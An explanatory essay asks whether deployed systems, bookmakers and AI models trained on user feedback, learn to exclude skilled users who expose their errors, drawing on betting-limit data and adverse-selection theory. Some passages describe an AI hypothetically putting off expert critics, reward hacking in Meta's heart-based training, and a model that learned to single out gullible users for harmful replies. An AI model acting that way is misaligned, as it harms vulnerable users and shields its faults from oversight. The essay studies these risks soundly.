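# When deployed models learn to exclude skilled users who reveal their weaknesses

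## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Bookmakers commonly cut the maximum stake for individual customers whose bets are too good, usually without closing their accounts. The trade calls this limiting. For example, a man has been betting up to £500 at a time on horse races with one online firm, and the odds he takes usually turn out to have been too generous. One morning he asks to bet £500 at the advertised odds, and the website offers him £4. His account is still open, and other customers can still bet the full amount at the same odds.

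Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* describes a real customer in a similar position to that bettor. Andi Peters, a former partner in an accountancy firm, usually bets £200 on a horse to win, and because of restrictions he now bets at about five per cent of his level ten years ago. He could not see why a firm would refuse him odds on a golfer that his wife or son could get. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, accepts the practice, holding that firms may act in their own commercial interests (SBC News, 2025). Its survey of almost 15 million accounts found that 643,779 were restricted. Restricted customers were about twice as likely to be in profit as active customers overall, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*. The practice is also debated in the United States, where CBS News covered it in *Online betting companies lavish losers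 with rewards while capping winners* in October 2026.

A similar worry applies to AI products. Some people are much better than others at catching a chatbot's mistakes or getting past its safeguards. Call a user skilled if he or she is more likely than most to notice, exploit or expose a system's errors. Call a system a deployed optimizer if it is in use and its owners, or a training process, keep adjusting its behavior to raise a measured quantity such as profit or user ratings. The claim is that a deployed optimizer can come to shut out its skilled users, and that its faults then survive for longer. It breaks into four steps:

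1. The system can recognize skilled users, at least better than chance.
2. Its objective, meaning the measured quantity, improves when those users are gone.
3. It has some action that removes or weakens them, such as a stake limit, a ban, a less capable version of the product, or answers so unhelpful that they give up.
4. Its errors then last longer than they otherwise would.

The first three steps are enough to produce exclusion, even if nobody intends it. The fourth matters to everyone else because the remaining users keep relying on a system that its best critics can no longer test.

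A bookmaker fits the first three steps easily, but an AI company fits them less well, probably because of the objective. A winning bettor takes the bookmaker's money, whereas someone who finds a hole in a chatbot takes nothing from the company directly, and the company may be glad to hear about it. If excluding that person benefits the company, it must do so indirectly, for instance through better average ratings or fewer embarrassing disclosures.

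Little research studies the four steps together. Economists have worked out when a trader gains by turning informed customers away, and machine-learning researchers have tested whether language models treat different users differently, but the two literatures are separate and use different methods. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment showing that a model can tell experts from novices would not show whether anything in its training rewards acting on the difference.

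### Adverse selection, from used cars to betting

Economists use the term "adverse selection" for the loss that a seller or price-setter suffers when better-informed people choose which deals to accept. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave the classic account, using second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Good and bad used cars have to sell at the same price because only the owner knows how good a car is.

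In a version of the model with dollar values, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so a car worth $1,000 to its owner is worth $1,500 to a buyer. If both sides could see each car's quality, every car could be sold and leave both better off.

If buyers cannot see a car's quality and the going price is $1,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them will keep them. The cars still for sale range in value from nothing to $1,000, so they average $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer. A buyer who has worked this out will not pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of cars worth between $750 and $1,000 also drop out, and the average value becomes $375 to owners and about $560 to a buyer. Each price cut leads the owners of the best remaining cars to withdraw them.

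At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. Above $2,000, every car is on offer, and the average one is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The average loss is $500 of value per car.

Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, traced the problem back to horse traders, who had to wonder whether they should want any horse that its owner was keen to sell. A bookmaker has the same problem as a seller, because the bookmaker posts the odds and the customer, who may know more, chooses the bet. The bookmaker has to wonder whether to sell a bet that this customer wants at those odds.

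Insurance is the closer parallel, and Akerlof discussed it in the same paper. People know more about their own health than an insurer does. When the insurer raises its premiums to cover the risk, the healthiest applicants leave, the remaining applicants are sicker on average, and the new premium is too low again. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance at any price. He also noted that insurers select applicants themselves. According to a textbook he cited, they tend to scrutinize people more closely if they ask for accident or health cover before an agent has approached them.

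The outcome is different when a business can observe the same customer more than once. In the car example, buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they can only adjust the price, and the market disappears. A bookmaker sees the same person bet repeatedly, so once it has some idea who is informed, it can refuse that person without changing the price. The market continues without the people who knew most about its mistakes, which would also explain how a man can be refused a bet that his wife can place.

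Excluding skilled customers can raise a bookmaker's profit even if its odds stay wrong. Suppose a bookmaker thinks two tennis players are evenly matched and offers odds of 1.90 on each, so a winning £1 bet returns £1.90. It expects to keep 5p of every pound bet. But one player actually has a 60% chance of winning. A £1 bet on her returns 0.6 × £1.90 = £1.14 on average, so the bookmaker loses 14p. A £1 bet on her opponent returns 76p on average, so the bookmaker gains 24p. The bookmaker still makes 5p per pound from customers who split their money evenly between the two players. A customer who spots the error bets only on the stronger player and costs the bookmaker an average of 14p per pound, so excluding that customer raises its profit.

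Spotting such errors doesn't require great forecasting talent. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, collected football odds from up to 32 bookmakers and treated the average as a good estimate of the true chances. If the average odds on a home win were 2.00, implying a 50% chance, they subtracted five percentage points as a safety margin and bet only if a bookmaker offered more than 1/0.45, or about 2.22. In a simulation on ten years of matches, the rule returned 3.5% on the money staked. It also made a profit over five months of real betting, but within a few weeks some bookmakers had severely limited the researchers' accounts, and the researchers eventually had to stop.

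That study complicates the fourth step. Kaunitz and colleagues point out that bookmakers sometimes offer over-generous odds on purpose, to attract customers or to balance bets already taken. In those cases, limiting a skilled bettor protects a discount the firm meant for other people and doesn't leave an error uncorrected.

### Training on user feedback

A chatbot doesn't post odds, so its equivalent of the bookmaker's profit must be something else the company measures, perhaps how users react to its answers.

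Companies adjust a language model after its initial training on text, and the established method relies on paid annotators who judge answers according to written guidelines. Training on user feedback replaces or supplements the annotators with the public. The signal might be a thumbs up or down, a heart, or simply whether the person comes back the next day. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they did it at Meta with the heart reactions in the company's chatbot:

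- They took replies from real conversations and labeled each one by whether the user had given it a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand had one, so they over-sampled those.
- They trained a smaller model on a million of these examples to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. A model that scores answers in this way is a reward model.
- They had the main model produce several answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained the model on the winners. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with their own sets of prompts, pulled alongside the one for hearts.

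In a randomized live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Training also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, some replies ended with repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal.

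Reward models are only one way of using such data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of how users can manipulate this kind of training, also lists methods that learn directly from pairs of answers or from likes and dislikes. It notes that companies retrain many models repeatedly on fresh batches of feedback. This repetition matters because current users shape the model that later users will get, while users who have left contribute no new feedback.

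Retention is whether users stay with a system, and so remain in the data it learns from. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down feedback on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, but it suggests that dissatisfied users drop out of the data even before anyone excludes them. It covers unhappy users in general, so it doesn't show whether skilled users are especially likely to be among those who leave.

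### Company rules, tuned systems and learned policies

The same tiny stake or useless answer can have any of three causes, and confusing these causes leads to faulty arguments on this subject.

Under a **company rule**, people decide to exclude a kind of customer and then carry out that decision. For example, a bookmaker's employee reviews a winning account and cuts its limit by hand. Others can identify the decision, and usually somebody can reverse it.

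With a **tuned system**, people choose a number and adjust the software until the number improves. Suppose a program sets each customer's maximum stake to maximize the expected profit from that account. Winners will end up with low limits, even though nobody wrote a rule against them. The Meta work has a milder version of this. Han and colleagues suggest checking the predicted rate of hearts before releasing any new model, along with other tests, and holding back models that would lower it. A model that corrected its users more bluntly might fail this check, even though nobody meant to put off the people who prefer bluntness.

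With a **learned policy**, training itself leads the model to act differently depending on what it infers about the user. Nobody wrote the distinction down, and possibly nobody knows about it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes the nearest experimental example. Researchers trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users in therapy-style conversations, some of whom would reward replies they should have rejected. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from cues earlier in the conversation. It gave them harmful replies and behaved normally with everyone else.

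The model in that experiment singled out gullible users rather than skilled ones, and it had no incentive to drive anyone away. The experiment does show that feedback training can produce a model that treats a small minority of users differently because the feedback rewards it. Extending this to a model that puts off experts requires a further assumption about what the feedback rewards, which the experiment did not test.

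The three cases require different evidence and different fixes. Bookmakers' deliberate limits are very weak evidence of what a neural network will learn by itself, and a policy learned in a simulation doesn't prove that any company's product has one. A firm can repeal a rule or change a metric, but somebody has to find a learned policy before fixing it, and tests that average over all users could easily miss behavior aimed at 2% of them. The cases can overlap, since a company that discovers what its tuned system is doing to skilled users and leaves it running is close to having a rule.

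### People who look for faults from outside

AI companies also seek out skilled users through external red-teaming, in which people outside the organization that built a system deliberately search it for faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the company works with experts in particular fields to evaluate its models' capabilities and risks.

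Some firms recruit outsiders to find faults, so they evidently benefit from knowing about them, which counts against the simplest form of the claim. But many skilled users find faults uninvited, such as an academic who probes a public chatbot or a tax lawyer who keeps noticing wrong answers about tax. A company could recruit some experts and suspend an uninvited one without seeing any inconsistency.

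The number the system is trained on may also fail to reflect the value of finding a fault. If the tax lawyer gives a thumbs down because an answer misstates the law, and someone else gives one because the tone was cold, a training method that uses only the thumbs counts both ratings the same.

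## How bookmakers identify and limit skilled bettors

A bet carries much more information about the person who placed it than a thumbs down on a chatbot's answer does about the person who gave it. The bookmaker records the stake, the odds, the market and the exact time, and once the event starts it can compare the odds the customer took with the final ones. Every account begins with a standard limit. The bookmaker then looks for signs of skill and lowers the limit if it finds them. It sometimes has staff check individual bets, and in many cases it eventually closes the account.

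### The default limit and the stake factor

All sportsbooks (the American term for sports bookmakers) limit how much any customer can win or stake. Fanatics, for example, set its general maximum payout at $1,000,000 per customer per day, according to house rules collected in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Packet* (2024). Within that limit, the maximum stake varies by market. A firm will usually accept much larger bets on the winner of the Super Bowl than on the number of corners in a minor football match, where it knows less and one well-informed customer could cause larger losses.

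The firm adjusts an individual customer's limit with a stake factor, which is the share of the normal maximum stake that the customer may bet. A customer with a factor of 0.05 can stake £25 on a match with a normal maximum of £500, or £100 on a match with a maximum of £2,000, at the same odds as everyone else. One number scales the customer's limits across the whole site, which is convenient for a firm like FanDuel. CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors* reports that FanDuel's representative Cory Fox told regulators the firm might offer 37,000 different bets at once. Some firms give a customer different factors for different sports, and a factor can be above 1 if the firm wants the customer to bet more.

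Bookmakers' terms usually allow this. According to Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Signals Intent to Regulate Sports Wagering Limits*, DraftKings reserves the right to cap bets per user at its sole discretion. Customers often discover their factor only when they try to place a bet. Jeff Edelstein, a betting writer, told the Massachusetts regulator that FanDuel's site showed him one limit for a bet before he logged in and a personal limit afterwards.

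### Why bookmakers don't wait for a customer to win

Profit becomes a reliable sign of a bettor's skill only after many bets. A customer with no skill who places 100 equal bets on 50–50 events at odds of 1.91 needs at least 53 wins to finish ahead, and has about a 31% chance of getting them. A skilled customer who picks winners 55% of the time at the same odds will make about 5% on her stakes in the long run, but she also has about a 31% chance of being behind after 100 bets. A bookmaker that limited every customer in profit would therefore limit many lucky customers and miss many skilled ones.

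Bookmakers have a faster measure in closing line value, which is how much better a bettor's odds were than the final odds before the event (the "closing line"). Suppose that on Monday a bookmaker offers 2.05 on one tennis player and 1.76 on her opponent. A customer stakes £10 on the first player at 2.05. Over the week other people back her too, the bookmaker cuts her odds, and by the start of the match both players are at 1.90. The customer's closing line value is

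2.05 / 1.90 − 1 = 0.079, or 7.9%.

Equal closing odds imply that each player has a 50% chance of winning. If that is right, the £10 bet returns 0.5 × £20.50 = £10.25 on average, a profit of 25p. This calculation doesn't depend on who won the match. A £10 bet at the closing odds of 1.90 returns only £9.50 on average, because of the bookmaker's margin. To break even on average, the customer needed odds of at least 2.00, about 5.3% better than the closing odds.

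Closing line value reveals skill after fewer bets than profit does. Suppose odds typically drift by about 5% in either direction between bet and kick-off, for reasons no customer could foresee. After 25 bets, luck would shift a customer's average closing line value by only about one percentage point. It would shift the average profit on even-money bets by about 19p per pound staked, enough to hide almost any realistic level of skill.

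The method relies on closing odds being close to the true chances, and in football they are. Kaunitz and colleagues grouped 479,440 matches by the probability implied by the average closing odds, then checked how often each result happened. For home wins, the implied probability matched the actual frequency almost perfectly (R² = 0.999) after they subtracted a constant of about three percentage points.

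Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker interviewed in *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025), ranked "beating the number" above winning as an early sign of a skilled customer. Wood (2023) wrote in *Talking Horses* that British bookmakers could flag an account after a few losing bets if the customer had taken better odds than the starting price, which is horse racing's closing line.

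The measure has at least two weaknesses. In a market where few people bet, the odds may never move toward the right price, so a real expert can look ordinary. The measure can also be partly circular. Beyers described using account notes to tell colleagues to be ready to move the odds when a particular customer was first to bet. If the firm cuts the odds because it respects a customer, its own reaction helps that customer beat the closing line.

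### Timing, markets and associates

A consultant's slides in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) list arbitrage, courtsiding, and automated or group betting as the other common reasons for limiting bettors.

Arbitrage means backing both sides of an event with different bookmakers when their odds disagree. If one firm offers 2.10 on a tennis player and another offers 2.10 on her opponent, betting £100 with each returns £210 whoever wins. The bettor doesn't need to predict the winner. One of the two bets always loses, so an arbitrageur can profit steadily overall and still show a loss at a particular bookmaker.

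In courtsiding, someone at the ground sees a goal or a point a second or two before the bookmaker can react, and bets before it adjusts its odds. The bookmaker's staff can spot these bets by their timing, and according to CBS Sports they will often cut that customer's limit sharply for the rest of the event.

Firms also compare accounts with one another. Right Angle Sports, a service that sells betting tips, texts its subscribers a bet to prepare and only then tells them whether it is real or a decoy. Subscribers may have one to ten seconds before the odds change. Beyers said a new tipster with a good record would go unnoticed until the same accounts started betting on the same things, or until their winnings drew attention. Staff would then check whether the accounts were in the same state and bet at the same moment. He was happy to take bets from followers of tipsters he had decided could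 not win.

One bettor whom bookmakers have limited, writing for the trade site InGame, suspects that some firms post bad odds on purpose to see who takes them. He admits he has no proof.

### From a warning sign to a closed account

At a Massachusetts hearing in September 2024, BetMGM's representative Jeremy Kolman said the company's trading team decided when to change a customer's stake factor, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). The team had no fixed definition of an "advantage player", the industry's term for a customer with an edge, and weighed many aspects of the customer's behavior together. A commissioner asked whether the analysis used artificial intelligence, and Kolman did not know. The regulator later put the same question to every operator in writing and promised to keep the answers confidential.

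The newsletter Huddle Up, drawing on conversations with professional bettors and industry specialists, reported a more automated process in which algorithms estimate an account's value from the moment a customer opens it, using details collected for legally required identity checks. Staff plainly limit some bettors by applying a company rule, and a tuned system probably limits others. No operator at the hearing described a model that had learned by itself to turn winners away.

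Staff can review a whole account or hold a single bet for approval. Account reviews sometimes go wrong. Fanatics' representative acknowledged mistakes with customer accounts, and Kolman said that someone who considered himself a casual bettor could be classified as an advantage player. BetMGM said it had resolved the cases of casual bettors classified this way.

Some restrictions apply to only part of an account. DraftKings said it tailored limits to a player's particular behavior and left the rest of the platform open. A firm can also block all betting by setting the stake factor to zero, or it can close the account.

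### An experiment that ran into the limits

Kaunitz and colleagues experienced much of this process as customers, using the betting rule described earlier. A £1 bet at odds of ω on an outcome with probability *p* makes *p*ω − 1 on average, so it is worth placing when ω is greater than 1/*p*. The probabilities implied by average odds are slightly too high because the odds include the bookmakers' margin. Based on past results, the excess was 3.4 percentage points for home wins, 3.7 for away wins and 5.7 for draws. The researchers tried subtracting between one and ten points and settled on five; six was as profitable but left half as many bets.

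They tested the rule in four stages, with a notional or real stake of $50 per bet:

| Stage | Period | Bets | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds | 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation at odds 1–5 hours before kick-off | Sept 2015–Feb 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Paper trading (live odds, no money) | Mar–Apr 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real betting | Apr–Sept 2016 | 265 | 7.2% |

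The first result probably slightly overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the five-point allowance after seeing how the simulated strategy performed. They also could not have placed those bets, since closing odds disappear as the match begins. The second simulation is a better test because it used later matches and odds that a customer could have taken. Its return was 4.8 standard deviations above the average for random bets at the best available odds.

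During paper trading, about 30% of the odds on the researchers' screen had already changed on the bookmaker's own site. When they reran the simulation without a random 30% of matches, it still made money.

The researchers then bet real money. A person checked each bet before placing $50 on it, but they missed many recommended bets because nobody was watching around the clock. The 265 bets they placed made $957.50, a return of 7.2% (the paper gives 8.5%, but that doesn't match its own figures). The paper gives both weeks and months as the time before bookmakers started to restrict the accounts. Some bets had to wait for manual inspection. When the researchers tried to stake $50, William Hill offered about $24, Interwetten $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. The researchers stopped betting, partly because the bets that bookmakers still accepted were unlikely to be a random sample of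 the good ones.

A person betting at random had about a 1 in 11 chance of doing at least as well as the researchers did across their paper trading and real bets, so even the complete record could not rule out luck at the usual 5% threshold. Each bookmaker had seen only some of the 265 bets. The firms didn't explain their decisions, but the profits alone can hardly have convinced them that these customers were skilled. They more likely noticed that the customers kept betting exactly when the firm's odds were higher than everyone else's.

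### How many accounts British bookmakers restrict

In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (2025), Andrew Rhodes, chief executive of the Gambling Commission, published results from the regulator's much larger survey, which covered 14,923,840 accounts active in the previous calendar year. Firms had restricted 4.31% of them. Of the restricted accounts, 62.17% had a reduced stake factor, 51.69% were closed, 19.15% remained open but could not bet, and 5.72% had restrictions only in particular markets.

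These figures add up to more than 100% because one account can have several restrictions. Rhodes inferred that firms reduce the stake factor on a large proportion of accounts before closing them. Based on the totals, at least 27% of the closed accounts must also have had their stake factor reduced, though the real share may be much higher.

The cuts in stake factor were mostly severe:

| Maximum stake, as a share of the normal one | Share of accounts with a reduced stake factor |
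|---|---|
| 90% to just under 100% | 6.04% |
| 50–89% | 7.50% |
| 10–49% | 29.43% |
| 1–9% | 36.22% |
| Above zero, up to 1% | 22.41% |

The shares sum to 101.6%, so some accounts presumably appear in more than one band. Well over half of these customers could stake less than a tenth of the normal maximum. If the normal maximum was £500, customers in the bottom band could bet at most £5.

Rhodes also gave the share of accounts in profit over their lifetime: 46.78% of restricted accounts, against 25.42% of all active ones. For losing accounts the figures were 51.29% and 72.54%. If they all cover the same accounts, it is possible to turn them round and ask how often a winner or a loser gets restricted:

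| | All active accounts | Restricted accounts | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In profit | 3.79 million | 301,000 | 7.9% |
| In loss | 10.83 million | 330,000 | 3.1% |

Firms had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of losing ones. This looks very imprecise at first, because most winners kept their normal limits and more than half of the restricted customers were losing money.

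But profit is a bad test of precision because it depends so much on luck. In the example above, 31% of customers with no skill were ahead after 100 bets. Luck alone could produce a share of winners like the British one, so most of the unrestricted winners are probably not experts whom the bookmakers missed. Some of the restricted losers will be skilled people having a bad run, or arbitrageurs who won at another firm. Others will be ordinary customers whom a bookmaker misjudged. The data don't separate these groups, so they can't be used to estimate how many restrictions were mistakes.

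Fanatics' figures from the United States look similar. Its representative told the Massachusetts regulator that nearly half of its limited customers were losing when it limited them, and that it did not restrict 90% of its winners, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors*. He offered this as proof that the company was "not looking at results". That seems right, but the alternative is to estimate future results, and limiting customers because the firm expects them to win still excludes them, even if they have lost so far.

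Keen bettors face restrictions much more often than one would expect from the 4.31% figure. In a Racing Post survey, 31.8% of respondents had at least one account restricted within a year. Racing Post readers bet more seriously than most people, and many hold several accounts. Someone with five accounts, each with an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, would have about a 20% chance of having at least one restricted. The chances are not actually independent, because whatever leads one bookmaker to restrict a bettor is likely to lead others to do the same.

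### The Massachusetts study

Massachusetts regulators collected the measure missing from the British data. They began after bettors complained that companies had limited their bets after regular wins. New England Public Media (2024) reported that the companies resisted at first, telling the regulator they did not want to discuss the subject in a public meeting. Only Bally's attended the first roundtable in May 2024. FanDuel argued that it had to keep its risk-management system confidential, according to Vixio's *Operators No-Show At Massachusetts Roundtable On Wagering Limits*. The regulators then held the September hearing and later made two requests for data.

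In its first request, in December 2024, the regulator asked each operator for every account with a stake factor above or below the default. For each account, it wanted the stake factor, the closing line value, and whether the customer had a VIP host, an employee who looks after especially valued customers. In its second request, in June 2025, it asked for the same accounts' figures about six months later.

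Massachusetts operators had limited 0.64% of accounts. Of these, 12.7% could stake less than 1% of the default, 57.6% could stake 1–24%, 11.9% could stake 25–49%, 14.3% could stake 50–74%, and 3.4% could stake 75–99%. The closest British figure is the 2.68% of active accounts with a reduced stake factor, rather than the 4.31% with any restriction, and it is still about four times as high. Part of the gap may arise because the British survey counted active accounts, whereas Massachusetts asked operators for everyone registered since they launched, which would include people who had stopped betting.

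The Massachusetts Gaming Commission found that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lowered limits, and those who did not were more likely to have raised ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs. The closing-line finding is better evidence that bookmakers target skill itself than the British profit figures are.

The study still doesn't settle how precisely firms identify skilled bettors. The regulator published the direction of the relationship but not its strength. For customers at the default factor, it asked firms only for the number of customers, not their closing line values, so the study could not count the skilled bettors whom firms had missed.

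More surprisingly, the second request showed that most stake factors had not changed in six months, even where closing line value had changed substantially. If firms were continually re-estimating each customer's skill, the limits should have followed performance at least loosely. Firms seem instead to classify a customer once and keep the label. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a person who can stake only a few dollars may place few bets, which leaves the firm with little new evidence. But the limit itself causes that shortage of evidence, so a customer classified by mistake may have no practical way to correct it.

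*Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that Commissioner Eileen O'Brien asked how people "get out of this box". The regulator's staff proposed, as one option, making operators manually review every limited customer's stake factor twice a year.

### What operators and bettors each say

Operators defend limits first as a way to control their losses. Fox said FanDuel wanted to avoid "unsustainable losses" to users who might have more information than the company did. BetMGM argued that limiting a small minority let it offer competitive odds to everyone else, and FanDuel argued that it allowed higher betting limits for other customers. The argument is coherent and follows from adverse selection, since a firm that cannot refuse its best-informed customers has to charge the others more to cover its losses to them. In making it, operators also admit that the limits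 target people who are likely to win. Jason Robins, the chief executive of DraftKings, told investors in 2021 that "People who are doing this for profit are not the players we want", though he later said he had meant true professionals.

FanDuel added that customers placed only 0.043% of bets in 2023 at their personal maximum. That figure is a poor measure of how many customers FanDuel limits, because someone who can stake only $3 may well stop betting and so add nothing to the count.

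Fraud and integrity concerns are harder to assess. Caesars described bots attached to real customers' accounts to place rapid bets, and several firms mentioned syndicates that spread bets across many people. A customer who usually stakes $25 and suddenly tries to stake $5,000 will also attract attention. Firms also commonly restrict customers for bonus abuse, or betting mainly to collect promotional offers, which costs the firm money even if the customer knows nothing about sport.

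But some of these problems call for a different remedy. O'Brien pointed out that a firm that suspects money laundering should exclude the customer, not just lower their maximum stake. She also asked why operators didn't deal with courtsiding by fixing their delayed game feeds or briefly stopping bets. They replied that the technology was difficult and that waiting for it would make the product worse for most customers. Crime prevention also can't explain the British totals, because the survey counted only commercial restrictions. According to Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed to ensure*, that category excludes restrictions imposed for money laundering, safer gambling or prohibited activity.

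Bettors complain about secrecy as often as they do about money. Customers told the Massachusetts regulator that firms had limited them without notice or any explanation of how to return to normal betting. DraftKings responded that detailed explanations would help people evade the controls. Fanatics had tried sending notices and received "nasty responses". FanDuel thought most of those who complained already knew the reason. *Massachusetts wants a good reason for 'limiting' sports bettors* reports that the state has since approved a rule requiring notice with an individual explanation.

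Critics at the hearing also objected that operators advertise betting as something anyone can win at and give perks to VIPs who lose heavily, while cutting off those who win. O'Brien said the complaints gave the impression that sportsbooks wanted to "ban or bankrupt" their customers, according to Legal Sports Report. The companies rejected this and pointed to their programs for customers in difficulty.

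Richard Schuetz, a former casino executive who now speaks for a bettors' group, raised a suspicion common among players that firms reject bets and then use the information in them to move their odds. Nobody at the hearing produced evidence of this. But O'Brien asked why firms could not drop the limits and use skilled customers' bets to correct their odds, and Fox answered that bets from limited customers still went through, so FanDuel could still learn from them. If the stake factor is low enough, the company risks only a few dollars to learn a skilled bettor's opinion.

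## When excluding informed customers pays

A bookmaker that suspects some customers know more than it does can respond in three ways. It can offer slightly worse odds on every bet, which drives away some ordinary customers. It can treat an informed customer's bet as evidence and change the odds before the next person bets, but it loses money on the informed bet. Or it can exclude the informed customer and give up what it would have learned from their bets.

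Charging only informed customers more usually has the same effect as excluding them. Someone who picks winners 55% of the time makes money at any odds above 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The bookmaker profits from her only at odds below that, which she will refuse. Personal prices probably work better on a loyal fan who will back the home team whatever the odds. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, a study of American bookmakers, found that the larger ones varied their prices according to each customer's betting pattern.

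Formal models of bookmaking often leave out exclusion. *Optimal Bookmaking* (Lorig, Zhou and Zou, 2019), for example, assumes that a bookmaker can influence the number of bets only through the price it sets. A firm that uses stake factors can also limit how much each customer bets.

### Charging everyone more

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who cannot tell informed customers from uninformed ones. The dealer trades a company's shares and quotes an ask price, at which customers can buy, and a bid price, at which they can sell. The gap between the two is the spread. Glosten and Milgrom showed that informed customers alone are enough to create a spread, even if the dealer has no costs and makes no profit.

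*Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) uses a simplified version that closely resembles a bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a tennis player wins and nothing if she loses, and each result is equally likely. Buying the contract is a bet on her, and selling it is a bet against her. A share *m* of customers already know the result, so they buy if she will win and sell if she will lose. The others buy or sell at random.

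If she is going to win, the next customer buys with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2. If she is going to lose, only uninformed customers buy, so the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. The two results were equally likely beforehand, so once somebody buys, the chance that she will win is

[(1 + *m*)/2] / [(1 + *m*)/2 + (1 − *m*)/2] = (1 + *m*)/2.

This is what the contract is worth to a dealer who has just seen a customer buy it. Competition between dealers pushes the ask down to that value. By the same reasoning the bid is (1 − *m*)/2, so the spread is *m*.

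If 10% of customers are informed, the dealer sells at 55 cents and buys at 45 cents. The contract is worth 50 cents on average to an uninformed customer, who therefore loses 5 cents per trade. An informed customer gains 45 cents, for instance by paying 55 cents for a contract that will pay $1. Over 100 trades, the dealer takes about $4.50 from the 90 uninformed customers and loses about $4.50 to the 10 informed ones, so the uninformed customers' losses cover the informed customers' gains.

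*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes a passage explaining that a wider spread reduces a dealer's losses to informed customers and raises its gains from everyone else. But customers also respond to what they pay. When Britain replaced a tax on bets with a tax on bookmakers' profits in 2001, the average cost of betting fell, and off-site betting doubled over the next year, according to research cited in Whelan's *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (2024). A bookmaker that worsened everyone's odds to cover its losses to a few experts could expect customers to bet less.

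Glosten and Milgrom found that if there are too many informed traders or they know too much, and the other traders are sensitive enough to price, no spread is wide enough for the dealer to break even, so trading stops. They noted that this is the same problem Akerlof described in the used-car market.

### Learning from the trade

The same dealer also learns from each trade. After one customer buys, the dealer's estimate of the contract's value rises from 50 to 55 cents, and the next quotes are about 60 cents to buy and 50 cents to sell. Once there have been *k* more purchases than sales, the estimate is

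1 / (1 + [(1 − *m*)/(1 + *m*)]^*k*).

If the player is going to win, informed customers keep buying while the random purchases and sales roughly cancel, so the price drifts toward $1. The speed depends heavily on how many informed customers there are. This table gives the average number of trades before the price first reaches 95 cents:

| Informed share of customers | First spread | Average trades to reach 95 cents |
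|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 cents | 40 |
| 10% | 10 cents | 150 |
| 5% | 5 cents | 600 |
| 1% | 1 cent | 14,800 |
| 0% | none | never |

Halving the informed share from 10% to 5% halves the first spread but makes learning four times slower. With no informed customers, the spread is zero and the price stays at 50 cents no matter how many people trade, because random trades contain no information about the player.

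Real dealers have to adjust their prices as values change, such as when an injury alters a player's chances. In *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, Das extended the approach to a dealer who tracks a changing value through trades by customers whose own information is imperfect.

The dealer must also be able to see what informed customers do. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) models a privacy mechanism that sometimes misreports to the dealer whether a customer bought or sold. If the report is no better than a coin toss, the spread again falls to zero. But informed customers still trade and win, so the dealer loses money to them without learning from their trades, whereas excluding them would remove both the losses and the chance to learn.

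Uninformed customers gain from exclusion in this simple model. They can buy or sell at 50 cents and break even on average, whereas before they lost 5 cents per trade. The price is badly wrong, but they buy and sell at random, so the error helps them as often as it hurts them. This supports the operators' argument that limiting a few people allows better odds for the rest. Exclusion harms anyone who relies on the price being accurate, and customers who tend to trade on the wrong side of the error.

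### How much exclusion adds to profit

Glosten and Milgrom's customers are anonymous, so their dealer has nobody to exclude. A bookmaker knows who holds each account. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, gives a formula that makes it easy to see what removing a group of customers does to profit:

profit per unit staked = (1 + *f*)*Q* − *f*.

Here *f* is what a winning bet earns per unit staked, and *Q* is the average share of the money on the losing side. The bookmaker keeps the losing stakes, *Q*, and pays *f* per unit on the remaining 1 − *Q*, which gives *Q* − *f*(1 − *Q*), the same expression rearranged. The formula assumes equal payouts on both sides and no ties.

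At the usual American odds, a customer risks $110 to win $100, so *f* is 100/110, or 0.909. If exactly half the money is on the losing side, the bookmaker's liabilities are balanced and it keeps 4.55% of everything staked. This share is called its hold.

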